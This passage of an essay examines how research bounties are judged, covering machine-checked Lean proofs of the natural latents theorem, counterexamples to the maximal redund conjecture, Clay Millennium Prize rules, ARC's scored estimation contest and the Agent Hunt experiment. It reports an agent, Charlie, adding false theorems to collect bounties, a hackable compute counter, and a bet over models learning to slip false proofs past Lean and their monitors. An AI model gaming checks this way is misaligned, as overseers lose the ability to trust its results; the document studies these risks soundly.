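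The theorem also gives no method for finding the deterministic latent it guarantees. In principle, a computer could try every possible function of the two variables. Two binary variables have four joint outcomes, which a function can group in 15 ways. If each variable has three values, there are 21,147 ways, and if each has four, there are more than 10 billion. The search is infeasible for two batches of die rolls. Lorell therefore wanted a constructive proof, one that includes a method for building the latent.

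A smaller constant may also help with understanding. When someone asked how low it needed to be, one person replied that if the true value is 2, a proof of 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with the problem's structure, while a nearly exact bound would have to use that structure. This is plausible, though computers can also produce long and obscure proofs of exact results. The researcher who had given up on Claude Fable promised to spend as long as necessary understanding the proof once someone reached a small constant. Olson's version comes with a blueprint, a readable outline linked to the Lean code, which a patient reader can now study.

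Publishing the unread proof was still worthwhile, because it let strangers reduce the constant from 1,771 to below 7. Lean checks every change, so they could replace parts of the argument without first understanding all of it or trusting one another's models. A prose proof of the same length and quality would probably have attracted no readers.

But when a number is easy to improve, people can end up working on it instead of on more important questions. The contributor who extended the theorem to more variables admitted using a lot of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on a problem that was a fun challenge but didn't seem particularly important to the wider research programme.

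### The wager on Lean's reliability

The checker itself can also be wrong. Lean has had several soundness bugs, which are errors that let a proof system accept a false statement. A programmer used one to produce a fake Lean proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers generated by a simple rule. The proof was a stunt to launch a company, and anyone who examined it could see that it was fake.

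In 2026, Max and Thomas, two specialists in formal methods (the use of mathematics to verify software), bet $256 on whether the next such case would be harder to detect. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written Lean proof of an apparently significant result, the proof passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, but the flaw still takes 48 hours or more to discover. The flaw can be a soundness bug or a statement that subtly fails to match the intended one. Otherwise, Thomas wins.

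Max argues that Lean is attractive to companies training models because it clearly accepts or rejects every proof, but that a model rewarded for accepted proofs is also rewarded for finding bugs that get false ones accepted. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and Max does not know whether its staff looked for them or its models came across them during training. A model that learned to get false proofs past both Lean and the people monitoring the model might also be good at deceiving people about other things.

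Thomas, who writes the kind of code that changes how Lean behaves, agrees that there are more bugs to find and that models will exploit them, but disagrees about detection. The same features that let an attacker tamper with Lean also let a defender inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel usually looks strange when inspected another way. In the Collatz case, the kernel accepted a malformed definition, but Lean reports an error if someone writes the definition out as ordinary Lean code and reads it back in. Comparator also exports proofs as plain data, so an investigator can examine them without running the attacker's code.

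Thomas worries most about small tricks hidden in enormous proofs, since a model can write 100 million lines. He concedes that the argument has little bearing on statements that don't match their intended meaning. This matters for bounties because the weak-latent mistake was of this kind, and nobody was trying to hide it. Comparator allows a second kernel to check the proof, which protects against a bug in one kernel but cannot correct a badly written challenge.

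Little doubt remains about the natural latents theorem. A soundness bug could in principle have helped a model prove something false, but several people have since produced different Lean proofs with much lower constants, and one of them rewrote the entire argument. If the theorem were false with a constant of 1,771, some pair of variables would have a ratio above that, but after more than a year of numerical searching, the highest ratio anyone has verified is only a little above 2.

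## The maximal redund bounty: an informal counterexample without a ruling

By July 2025, while their first natural latents bounty was still open, Wentworth and Lorell had posted a second one with a more ambitious conjecture. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, they offered $500 for a proof that any two variables have a single best summary of the information they share. One reader sketched a counterexample in the comments and another later posted a more formal one, but there is no record of a ruling on either.

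### One variable that captures every redund

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable Γ a redund over X₁ and X₂ if either alone gives as much information about Γ as both together. Suppose someone draws a playing card. One person sees only its suit, and another sees its colour and whether it is a picture card. The colour is a redund because both people know it. The suit is not, because the second person can't tell hearts from diamonds. A redund meets the redundancy conditions for a stochastic natural latent, but it doesn't have to account for all the dependence between the two variables.

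An approximate redund has an error of at most ε, meaning that I(Γ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Γ; X₁ | X₂) are both at most ε. The conjecture is that for any X₁ and X₂ there is a maximal redund Ω with three properties:

- Ω is itself a redund, with an error not much larger than ε.
- For every redund Γ with an error of at most ε, I(X₁, X₂; Γ | Ω) is not much larger than ε. Someone who knows Ω therefore learns little more about Γ from the two variables.
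- H(Ω | X₁, X₂) is not much larger than ε, so the two variables together nearly determine Ω.

The order of the quantifiers means that one Ω has to work for every Γ. If each Γ could have its own Ω, the first two conditions would be trivial, because Γ could serve as its own Ω.

The exact case, where every error is zero, has a short proof. It uses a graph with a point for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, where two points are connected if those values can occur together. In the card example, hearts and diamonds both connect to "red picture card" and "red plain card", and the black cards form a separate group. For any exact redund Γ, the probabilities given "hearts" must be the same as those given both "hearts" and "red picture card", which must be the same as those given "red picture card" alone. The same holds for every connection, so the probabilities are the same throughout a group.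 The group's label (here, the colour) is a function of either variable alone, so it is a redund. It is maximal because once the group is known, the card gives no further information about Γ.

This proof fails once errors are possible. If one card in a million is a misprint that shows a heart in black, the red and black groups become connected. Every card then has the same label, so the label carries no information, although both people still almost always know the colour.

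### The second $500

The "+ $500" in the title was the first bounty. A maximal redund with good enough error bounds would also have proved the first conjecture, so one proof could have earned $1,000. The posters stated this without a derivation, and a commenter worked one out in several attempts. A stochastic natural latent is a redund, so Ω captures nearly everything the two variables reveal about it, and Ω then accounts for their dependence nearly as well as the latent does. Ω is also nearly determined by X₁ alone, because

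H(Ω | X₁) = H(Ω | X₁, X₂) + I(Ω; X₂ | X₁)

and both terms on the right are small. The same holds for X₂, so Ω is a deterministic natural latent.

The judgement clause on error bounds and the possible partial award for a counterexample were much the same as in the first bounty. This offer also allowed the posters to divide the money among people who had published key steps.

On 22 August 2025, the day they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell added a note to the top of the second bounty, cutting the total to $500 because the earlier bounty had been claimed "(By us.)". That proof failed in October. They withdrew their claim on the first bounty's page, but the note on the second was still there in December, and there is no sign that they ever removed it. Anyone who read only the second post would have concluded that the first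 problem had been solved and that a solution to both was worth half as much as before.

### What the notation cost solvers

The post stated most of its conditions as diagrams of arrows between variables, and several readers had to translate them before they could start. One reader found the diagram for the second condition confusing, rewrote all three conditions in ordinary logical symbols, and asked whether the order of the quantifiers was right. A poster confirmed that it was. Another reader had to work out how to rewrite the redundancy conditions as conditional mutual information, and a poster mentioned only afterwards that this works for every diagram in the post.

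The phrase "approximately deterministic function" caused more trouble. A function's output is normally fixed by its input, so it isn't obvious what an approximate version would be. Because the question had "come up twice", Lorell eventually added a note for bounty hunters explaining that the conditional entropy only has to be very small. A follow-up added that the "function" in Lorell's note could be random.

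One prospective solver asked for a link to the definition and a short explanation of why the result mattered, but had found most of this in earlier posts by the time a poster replied. The solver also asked how hard the posters had tried, how difficult they expected the proof to be, and whether they had an example of a maximal redund in the approximate case. The reply did not address these questions. The solver had suggested reasons for withholding some of the answers, such as not discouraging people, but these apply less well to the example. Someone looking for an example would naturally have tried a coin and an unreliable report of it, the pair used in the counterexample.

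### Many copies of a noisy coin

The first counterexample came from a commenter who had met nearly the same problem in separate work on abstraction and recognised it as a generalisation of Gács–Körner common information, a measure of what two people can each work out with certainty from their own data. Information theorists had spent years looking for a good general measure of redundant information, but the commenter thought they had found only special cases and improvised definitions.

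The commenter first suggested testing the conjecture numerically by generating many sets of variables and training a network to produce the highest-entropy Ω that still qualified as a redund. The next step was to train other redunds to be as unrelated to Ω as possible and check whether Ω still captured them. Even if the conjecture failed for strange distributions, it might hold for realistic ones. The commenter then wrote "Actually nevermind" and described a distribution for which the conjecture seemed to fail.

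The idea is that some shared information may be "toxic", meaning that nobody can separate it from information that only one variable has. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a report of it that is wrong 1% of the time. The coin toss is a redund with an error of 0.081 bits, which is the uncertainty left for someone who has only the report. The toss and the report share the other 0.919 bits. (The formula in the comment omits a 1 from the shared information, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

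Take many independent pairs like this one, and let X₁ be all the tosses and X₂ all the reports. Each toss is still a redund with an error of 0.081 bits, so Ω has to capture every toss. The obvious choice for Ω is a list of all the tosses, but someone who has only the reports is uncertain about each entry, and the uncertainties add up. With 100 pairs the list has an error of 8.1 bits, or 100ε, and the multiple grows without limit as more pairs are added.

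The same example defeats another reader's suggestion to define Ω as the collection of all redunds. A poster had called that a natural starting point that would need modification, partly because of its excess entropy. Here the list of tosses has no excess entropy, since X₁ determines it completely, but it is still not a redund.

The commenter said that the argument wasn't fully formalised. A more cleverly chosen Ω might store a blurred version of each toss that kept nearly all the shared information and almost none of the private information. Finishing the proof required showing that removing private information always removes enough shared information to prevent this. The commenter thought this claim was intuitively obvious ("the universe isn't that kind") but probably annoying to prove, and not exciting enough to be a priority. The comment included an attempted proof by o3, an OpenAI model,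 which the commenter had not verified and was tired of checking for mistakes.

### Completing the argument

The posters' own proof of the exact case fills the gap. Because the pairs are independent, the error of Ω over all the pairs is at least the sum of its errors on each pair. If Ω is allowed an error of 3ε, or 0.24 bits, its average error over 1,000 pairs is at most 0.00024 bits per pair, and this limit approaches zero as the number of pairs grows.

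If the error on a pair were exactly zero, Ω would be an exact redund over one toss and its report. All four combinations of toss and report can occur, so they form a single connected group, and an exact redund carries no information about them. If the error is tiny, Ω can therefore carry only a tiny amount of information about the pair. With enough pairs, Ω must carry almost no information about at least one toss, which leaves nearly a full bit of uncertainty about that toss, while the conjecture allows only 0.24 bits.

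The same argument works for any bound that shrinks to zero with ε, not just 3ε. Making the reports more reliable eventually brings the bound below one bit, and enough copies then produce a contradiction. The sketch was therefore correct, and it rules out much more than bounds with a small constant, though nobody in the thread wrote out this last step.

The refutation doesn't conflict with Lorell's 2026 proof of the first conjecture. That theorem is useful only when a good natural latent exists, and a natural latent must both be nearly a redund and account for nearly all the dependence between the two variables. With enough noisy pairs, no variable meets both conditions.

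### The string that is sometimes erased

Some time after December 2025, Grisha Pochuev posted another counterexample in the same thread, with a preprint and code. X₁ is a random string of n bits. X₂ is a copy of X₁, except that with probability ε the entire copy is erased. Each bit is a redund with an error of exactly ε, since someone with only X₂ lacks that one bit of information with probability ε.

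Ω must reveal every bit almost all the time. If it contains the string when X₂ is erased, someone with only X₂ is missing all n bits, which gives an error of nε. If it drops the string whenever X₂ is erased, it reveals that the erasure happened, which someone with only X₁ could not have known. This causes an error that doesn't depend on n. If Ω is a plain copy of X₂, this error is about 11ε when ε is 0.001 and 21ε when ε is one in a million, and the multiple keeps growing as ε shrinks. Pochuev concludes that no pair of fixed constants can work for the first two conditions, even without the third. This is right, but the proof requires both a small ε and a large n.

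Pochuev's example is easier to check than the sketch, but it rules out less. A copy of X₂ captures every redund to within ε, and its own error goes to zero as ε does, though more slowly than any constant multiple of ε. A solver could therefore still hope for a theorem with a slightly weaker bound. The noisy-coin argument, once someone completes it, would rule out that theorem too. The posters tied payment to how much hope a counterexample destroyed, so under their terms the informal comment may have deserved more than the formal preprint.

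Pochuev asked the posters whether they agreed and how they would assess the result under the counterexample provision. The thread contains no answer from them, no reply to the earlier sketch, and no record of payment for either. When Lorell announced the 2026 proof, a reader asked whether there had been any progress on redunds, including any rephrasing of the conjecture. Lorell answered the reader's other questions but not that one.

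### Allowing more error for more shared information

The author of the sketch also proposed a repair. The list of all the tosses is no worse, in proportion, than a single toss, because 92% of the information in either is shared. The commenter suggested that the error allowed for Ω should grow with the amount of information it shares, which the comment defines for two variables as

SH(Ω) = H(Ω) − H(Ω | X₁, X₂) − the larger of I(Ω; X₂ | X₁) and I(Ω; X₁ | X₂)

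The first subtraction removes pure noise, and the second removes information that only one variable reveals. More generally, a variable might count as a redund if SH is a large enough fraction of its entropy, perhaps after subtracting the noise from that entropy too.

This deals with the noisy coins, but the new standard is considerably weaker. With 1,000 pairs, the list of tosses would qualify even though someone with only the reports lacks 81 bits of it. Ω would then no longer have to be nearly determined by each variable alone, so the argument that the second conjecture implies the first would fail. Also, if the standard required 95% shared information, a variable with 100 shared bits could also include five bits known only from X₁ and still pass.

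The commenter also suggested restricting the conjecture to variables with a sparse, hierarchical structure, reasoning that physics tends to produce such variables. This would keep the strict measure of error but require a precise definition of the structure. The posters adopted neither proposal, and the bounty still describes the original conjecture.

### Wentworth's channel capacity bounty

In 2023, Wentworth had offered $500 for solving a problem whose answer was a description rather than a yes or no. Alice chooses a function that turns a string of n bits into a 0 or a 1. Bob sees its output for m random strings, but only s randomly chosen bits of each string. The problem was to find how often Alice should choose each function to maximize the information Bob's observations carry about her choice, a maximum called the channel capacity.

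Wentworth was interested in functions that are insensitive to missing inputs. The majority bit of a long string is usually clear when 10% of the bits are hidden, but hiding a single bit makes it impossible to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Shared concepts presumably need this insensitivity, since a child learning the word "apple" doesn't see exactly what the parent sees.

An answer had to explain, in terms a person could interpret, which functions were most likely and how quickly the probability fell for others. Neither a proof that a best distribution exists nor a program that needed an impossible amount of computing time would earn anything. Wentworth might pay part or all of the money for variations on the problem, depending on how useful he found them. The deadline was the end of June.

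The most successful answer covered the case where Bob sees unlimited examples. For every choice of visible bits and every setting of them, he can then work out how many of the matching strings produce a 1. He can tell two functions apart exactly when their counts differ. Alice should therefore make every group of indistinguishable functions equally likely. If she also divides the probability evenly within each group, a function in a larger group is less likely than one in a smaller group.

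With two-bit strings and one visible bit, there are 16 functions. Fourteen are distinguishable from all the others, but "the bits differ" and "the bits match" look the same. Alice should give each of the 14 a probability of 1/15 and divide the last 1/15 between the other two. She can divide it however she likes, as another commenter's proof implies, so the best distribution isn't unique, contrary to the assumption in the bounty's terms.

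Other readers tried error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that it survives noise, but did not find a solution. One reader could not tell whether the obstacle was "a bug in the solution or a bug in the problem", because the strings, unlike the world, are random. Another objected that almost no random strings would represent an apple.

Wentworth replied that the unlimited-examples answer qualified for at least some prize money, and that the amount would depend on the other entries. He added that the answer would be stronger with an interpretable function to represent each group. The solver therefore learned before the deadline that the work had earned something and how to improve it. Neither author of a redund counterexample was told this about their own work. There is no record of the final amount or of a payment. In April 2024, more than nine months after the deadline,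 the bounty was still on the AI Alignment Forum's *Bounties & Prizes (active)* list.

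## Judging without the author: committees, scoreboards and proof checkers

Only Wentworth and Lorell could rule on the redund counterexamples, so when they gave no ruling, the solvers had nobody else to ask. Other prizes use a committee, an automatic score or a proof checker for part of the decision, but the author still makes many choices when writing the task.

### A committee after a two-year wait

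The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out terms that the institute's board approved in September 2018. Solvers cannot submit anything directly to the institute. They must first publish in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute accepts on expert advice. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians, which the institute judges from the articles, conferences and awards devoted to it. If the institute then thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints an advisory committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field.

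By that point, referees and two years of readers have already looked for mistakes, so they, rather than the people who posed the problem, have done most of the work of checking the proof. But the committee only advises the institute, which decides whether a solution is complete, whether mathematicians have accepted it and whether it answers the official question. The institute can also change the rules, and it doesn't have to explain a rejection. Its deliberations normally stay private for 50 years. ARC at least published the counterexamples that had defeated most ELK proposals.

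The rules cover negative answers in more detail than those of any alignment bounty. For two problems, an answer in either direction can win the $1 million prize. One is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The other is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. For the other problems, the institute may pay the full prize for a counterexample that "effectively resolves" the question.

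A counterexample may instead show only that the problem needs rewording or has an exceptional case. For example, 2 is a counterexample to "every prime number is odd", but "every prime number above 2 is odd" is still true. The Clay Mathematics Institute may then give the finder a small award from separate funds, in an amount it chooses, and the full $1 million stays available for the reworded problem. The natural latents posters had promised part of the same $500 for a counterexample, so paying it would have left less for anyone who proved a repaired conjecture.

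The Navier–Stokes problem shows how much still depends on how a problem is worded. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, it establishes two of the alternatives in the official description, in which a smooth flow breaks down under an external force. It therefore doesn't settle whether a smooth flow can break down without such a force. Anyone who cared mainly about the unforced case might feel that OpenAI had answered a different question, but the official description lists the forced alternatives, so a solver could know in advance that they would count.

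Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and referred readers to the rules. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the Lean proof, but running it doesn't show where the ideas came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had asked whether OpenAI followed directions from his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denied this, and later credited both men with concurrent work on a related problem. The prize rules let the institute include the author of an earlier published insight in an award, but they don't mention unpublished insights, so they might not help in a dispute like this one.

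### The Riemann hypothesis and human understanding

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a Lean proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean community verified the proof the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but did not award the prize. The institute expected an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that its rules were written when formal verification was much less developed, but said that their principles still held because they concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

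The 2018 rules require general acceptance but don't mention understanding. With a traditional proof the two usually come together, because mathematicians accept an argument after enough of them have followed it. With a Lean proof, mathematicians can agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true before any of them can explain why. The institute has the right to interpret its own rules, and wanting an explanation is reasonable for a prize meant to deepen human knowledge. Still, someone who read the rules in October could have assumed that agreement about correctness was enough. The December statement comes close to a restatement, for a prize 2,000 times larger than the natural latents bounty. Lorell's unread proof had left the same gap between correctness and understanding in August.

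The process will be slow. If a qualifying journal published the proof in January 2027, the institute could not award the prize before January 2029. The institute has awarded its prize for only one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, and the award came in 2010, according to MathWorld.

A $500 bounty can't pay for a committee. At $100 an hour, it buys three experts an hour and 40 minutes each, while Gillen and Harwood spent about 20 hours on the 2025 natural latents proof before they found its flaw. The waiting period is easier to copy. The flaw came to light about eight weeks after publication, so keeping the bounty open for three months after any proof appeared would have been long enough to catch it. But waiting only helps if somebody reads the proof, and a small problem attracts far fewer readers than the Riemann hypothesis.

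### ARC's scoreboard for predicting a network's output

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to avoid judging most contest entries. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduced a contest on AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, with at least $100,000 for its later rounds. ARC noted that its earlier prizes had been for teaching or for problems less central to its research. This contest concerned a core problem, and progress on it could be measured with a number.

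The task uses a simple neural network with random weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results for each neuron and replaces negative totals with zero. An entrant writes a program that receives the weights and predicts the average output of every neuron in the last layer when the inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and take the average. For a single neuron with a standard normal input, a formula immediately gives the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 samples typically misses this by about 0.006, and cutting that error to a tenth takes a million samples. In a deep network, the later layers receive inputs that are no longer normal or independent, and no exact formula is available. ARC hopes for "mechanistic" methods that work out the averages from the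 weights without sampling. It eventually wants to find out whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation, and running the system on many inputs might never produce that situation.

The contest compares each prediction with a reference average from a very large sample. As AIcrowd first described it, the score for each network is

score = mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used / computation allowed)

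The final score is the average over many networks, and lower is better. In Phase 1, the first prize round, the compute allowance was enough to run the network on roughly 65,000 inputs by the ordinary method. If a program exceeds the limit on a network, the grader replaces its predictions with zeros. The minimum of 0.5 prevents an inaccurate program from winning just because it uses little compute.

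The table shows four public results from Phase 1, taken from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the methods that entrants had published. Errors and scores are in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Entry | Main method | Error | Score | Score ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pranay212 | Sampling | 1.55 | 1.23 | 0.80 |
| kaileh57 | Sampling | 2.09 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Sampling with a correction | 1.89 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
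| Team Puffi, second entry | Mechanistic | 26.6 | 16.5 | 0.62 |

The entry by pranay212 was the most accurate of the four but scored worse than two others because it used more computation. Two of the ratios are below 0.5, the minimum in the formula above, so the organisers must have lowered it by then.

### Rules against exploiting the score

Entrants judged by a score may try to raise it without improving their method. The contest counts computation with a program called flopscope, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) warned from the start was "definitely hackable", for example by changing a count held in memory. ARC told entrants that they were responsible for avoiding this even if a language model wrote their code. Entrants could also tune a program to the networks on the public leaderboard, so each team chooses one final entry, and the organisers rank these entries on new networks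 generated from a private seed.

In Phase 1, programs could do calculations outside flopscope, and the contest counted that time against them at an unfavourable rate. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) prohibits compiled code, parallel processes and any other way of doing arithmetic that flopscope doesn't count. Programs get 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping, and the organisers may disqualify an entry that uses this time for real computation, even if it stays under the limit. Automatic checks flag suspicious entries, AI agents may examine them further, and a person reviews whatever remains unresolved. The organisers also decide whether a bundled file is "genuinely data", which requires judgement about cheating rather than mathematical merit.

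The first public results showed why such rules were necessary. Two entries scored 0.00095 and 0.015 in the table's units, about 1,000 and 60 times better than Team Puffi's best. No published technique could explain errors that small. When the organisers rescored the leaderboard at the end of Phase 1, they removed both entries, and the other scores barely changed. The census describes the two scores as "removed, not explained", because the organisers had not said publicly what the programs did.

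The private ranking for Phase 1 was still in progress when Phase 2 opened. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and winners were due to be announced on 15 November, according to a participant's question to AIcrowd. There is no public record of a final ranking or a payment in either phase.

ARC also changed the problem between rounds, as it had said it might. The warm-up network had 8 layers of 256 neurons, and the Phase 1 network had 32 layers of the same width. The best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations on sampling, which ARC had not hoped to encourage. For Phase 2, the organisers chose 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make a family of mechanistic methods more competitive. The change was open and applied equally to everyone, but it shows that an author who gives up the choice of winner can still influence which kind of method wins by choosing the test. An entrant who had spent July perfecting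 a sampling method for deep, narrow networks started Phase 2 with a less favourable problem.

### What the score can miss

Team Puffi's second entry scored about 18 times worse than its first, so it would count as a failure on a pure scoreboard. But according to jamesrahenry, it was the first structural advance in its family of mechanistic methods since the original survey. These methods track a few numbers that describe the distribution of values in each layer, such as the averages and how strongly pairs of neurons vary together. Adding more detailed numbers requires an enormous amount of computation. Team Puffi found a compressed way to keep some of the detail, which reduced the error by 77% compared with a version of ARC's own method on a common set of networks. If ARC can extend the idea, it may be more valuable than another small improvement in sampling.

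Proofs that something cannot work fare even worse, because they have no score. The entrant kaileh57 used a fixed, very evenly spread set of 66,048 input points, and proved that in an idealised model of the network no other fixed set of that size, with non-negative weights on its points, could do more than about 0.02% better. Other researchers can therefore stop looking for better sets of that kind. In the 2023 matrix prize, ARC had offered the same $5,000 for a lower bound as for an algorithm. Another entrant, trim_qewas, had a middling score but ruled out 54 families of methods by replacing one quantity inside a working estimator with its true value and measuring how much the result improved. If even the true value wouldn't produce a leading score, nobody needs to spend weeks estimating that quantity better.

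A score also doesn't show why a method works. Team Puffi reported that adding one missing group of points to a standard sampling set reduced the error by 19%. Another entrant, ely2sh, measured an improvement of about 0.9% from what seems to be the same change. Both had strong scores, but the leaderboard can't show which explanation is right.

Entrants competing for the score had little reason to publish such details before the end. The original survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a participant who examined 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had beaten their own, nearly all without any public explanation. ARC anticipated part of this problem by reserving a fifth of the money for algorithmic contributions. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists $40,000 for the best scores and $10,000 for a contribution in Phase 1, with both amounts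 doubled for Phase 2. To win a contribution prize, an entrant must describe the method well enough for others to reproduce it. ARC judges contributions by how much they improve its understanding, and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. Scores therefore decide 80% of the money, and ARC's own judgement decides the rest, which is reserved for the work it most wanted.

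The arrangement is far too expensive for most small bounties. The $150,000 pool would pay for 300 bounties of $500, and it doesn't include the work of building flopscope, running every entry and answering questions. Even a participant who reports a problem with the software can earn between $500 and $5,000. The scoreboard can be much simpler when a problem already has an obvious number to improve. For the constant in Lorell's 2026 proof, Lean alone was enough. But most questions in the earlier bounties had no such number, and ARC could not have scored an ELK proposal automatically.

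### Agent Hunt and statements nobody could change

A proof checker suits a bounty with a yes-or-no condition better than a score does. In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) tested a small market in which AI agents earned simulated money for formal proofs. The agents worked through about 200 pages of an algebraic topology textbook, and the proof checker Megalodon checked their proofs, much as Lean would.

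First, one AI agent spent about eight hours turning the textbook's definitions and theorems into formal statements. It produced 230 definitions and 393 theorems without proofs. It also estimated the difficulty of each theorem and what a proof would cost at $100 an hour, and these estimates became the bounties. They totaled about 45,000 tokens, each representing a simulated dollar. Four other agents, named Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dave, then competed for the bounties. Two ran on OpenAI models and two on Anthropic models.

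An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of its bounty, and would then receive the full bounty even if another agent proved it. Each agent could hold ten reservations. Agents could also state new lemmas and offer bounties for them. To stop agents from making a theorem easier and then collecting the money, the researchers banned changes to existing definitions and theorem statements from the start, and a script checked each new version of the file against the last.

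In about two and a half days, the file grew from 19,000 to 121,000 lines. The agents fully proved several substantial theorems, but the textbook was still far from complete. The bounties that agents created were small, and those with an identifiable creator totalled 709 tokens. Creators collected 279 of those tokens themselves, and other agents collected 114. Bounties worth 312 tokens remained unsolved, and agents removed or rewrote bounties worth the other 4 tokens. Brown and colleagues did not run the same task without bounties, so the experiment doesn't show whether the market helped.

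The worst statement they found was a definition of cosine and sine. It defined them as any two continuous functions c and s with c(0) = 1, s(0) = 0, c² + s² = 1 and the usual formulas for adding angles. Cosine and sine meet these conditions, but so do the constants 1 and 0. The point (cos x, sin x) travels around a circle as x increases, but (1, 0) never moves, so nobody could use the definition to prove that (c(x), s(x)) goes around the circle even once.

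Brown and colleagues suspect that this mistake contributed to the agents' failure to prove a central theorem about loops on a circle. The agents did write a proof of the Brouwer fixed-point theorem, which implies that moving the points of a disc continuously within the disc leaves at least one point in place, but that proof depends on the unproved loop theorem. The first agent had checked its definitions repeatedly and reported no known problems, and the researchers had inspected them too. Because the rules barred changes to statements, the agents couldn't correct the mistake and could only work around it by adding a new definition. Banning changes to the wording therefore prevents problem drift but also preserves errors. A small bounty could allow corrections before a stated date and publish each one, as ARC did when it added the missing diagonal to its matrix question.

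The paper doesn't count trivial lemmas, but it shows that minor ones can be useful. Alice collected 100 tokens for proving that a certain set of loops forms a group, a basic algebraic structure. Her proof used 11 small results that Bob had added without a bounty, such as the fact that every member of the group contains at least one loop. Bob received nothing for them. Megalodon could confirm that the proof depended on his results, but the rules had no method for pricing them.

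The textbook gives no proofs for its exercises, so the first agent priced them far too low, and Charlie once wrote 800 lines for 10 tokens. The researchers then told the agents to avoid exercises where possible. In another case, Bob had nearly finished a 3,716-line proof but had already used all ten reservations. Alice replaced it with a complete proof and took the bounty. The division of the reward could seem unfair even if every line of Alice's proof was correct.

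People also had to supervise the checking. Charlie used the wrong version of Megalodon, added false theorems and collected bounties for them. The researchers noticed during a manual inspection, reset Charlie's balance and tightened the rules. A checker can therefore replace human judgment of whether a proof is valid only if someone controls which version runs and which assumptions are allowed. The author still decides what the statement means and how large the reward is, as they would with Lean.

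The experiment used about $150 worth of AI subscriptions, less than a third of a $500 prize. That doesn't include the time the researchers spent writing the rules, adapting Megalodon and inspecting the file several times a day. For a single conjecture, checking would cost almost nothing, and most of the effort would go into writing the formal statement. A poster could pay two people to write it independently and confirm that the versions agree before opening the bounty. For the natural latents theorem, a volunteer made that comparison only after the proof existed.

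## Why a counterexample is easier to check than a proof but harder to reward

A claim about all cases is false if it fails in one. The number 9 refutes "every odd number above 1 is prime", and anyone can check this by dividing 9 by 3, no matter who found the example or how. A proof takes much more checking because its conclusion depends on every step. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 60%. The philosopher Imre Lakatos remarked in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and that it sometimes takes decades.

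A counterexample can also refute a proof without refuting its conclusion. Lakatos called a counterexample "local" if it refutes a step in the proof and "global" if it refutes the conjecture. Gillen and Harwood's 2025 counterexample to the resampling lemma was local.

### One case or a whole family

A single example can refute a bound with a specific constant, as the circle of 30 points refuted a constant of 2. But the natural latents conjecture, in its most general form, is only that some single constant works for every pair of variables. A defender can answer an example with a ratio of 2.5 by proposing a constant of 3, and can raise the constant again for any larger ratio, so refuting the conjecture takes a family of examples whose ratios grow without limit.

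A single pair of variables could refute the conjecture only if its stochastic error were zero and its deterministic error were nonzero, and the proof of the exact case rules that out. Harwood and Gillen's computer search found ratios up to about 1.82, so it could refute a constant of 1.8, but it could not have refuted the conjecture unless the ratios had kept rising from one example to the next.

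Counterexamples are also harder to check because the conjecture says that a good deterministic latent exists. Anyone who claims that a particular pair has none must show that every possible label is bad. In the 2025 bounty thread, for example, an eighth label did much better than the seven that a commenter had checked. A solver can go through every label for two binary variables, but larger variables require a general argument. Such a counterexample is easier to check than a proof only if the argument for it is short.

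### A bit revealed once in a hundred times

In August 2026, a short counterexample of this kind appeared in the discussion of Lorell's machine-checked theorem. The contributor who was extending the theorem to more variables disliked that it added the three errors together. They wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent leaves no more dependence between the two variables than the stochastic latent does, and its redundancy errors are at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's. Another reader replied with a counterexample by Claude Opus 5 and admitted that the subject was "above my head".

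Let X be a fair bit and let Y be a copy of X that is flipped with probability q. The stochastic latent reveals X with probability λ, decided by a separate random draw, and is otherwise blank. X and Y are as dependent as before when the latent is blank and independent once it reveals X, so the remaining dependence is (1 − λ) × I(X; Y). Someone who knows X learns nothing about the latent from Y, so one redundancy error is zero. The other is λ × h(q), where h(q) is the uncertainty about X for someone who knows only Y.

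With q = 0.1, h(q) is 0.469 bits, and X and Y share the other 0.531 bits. The table compares the stochastic latent at λ = 0.01 with two deterministic ones.

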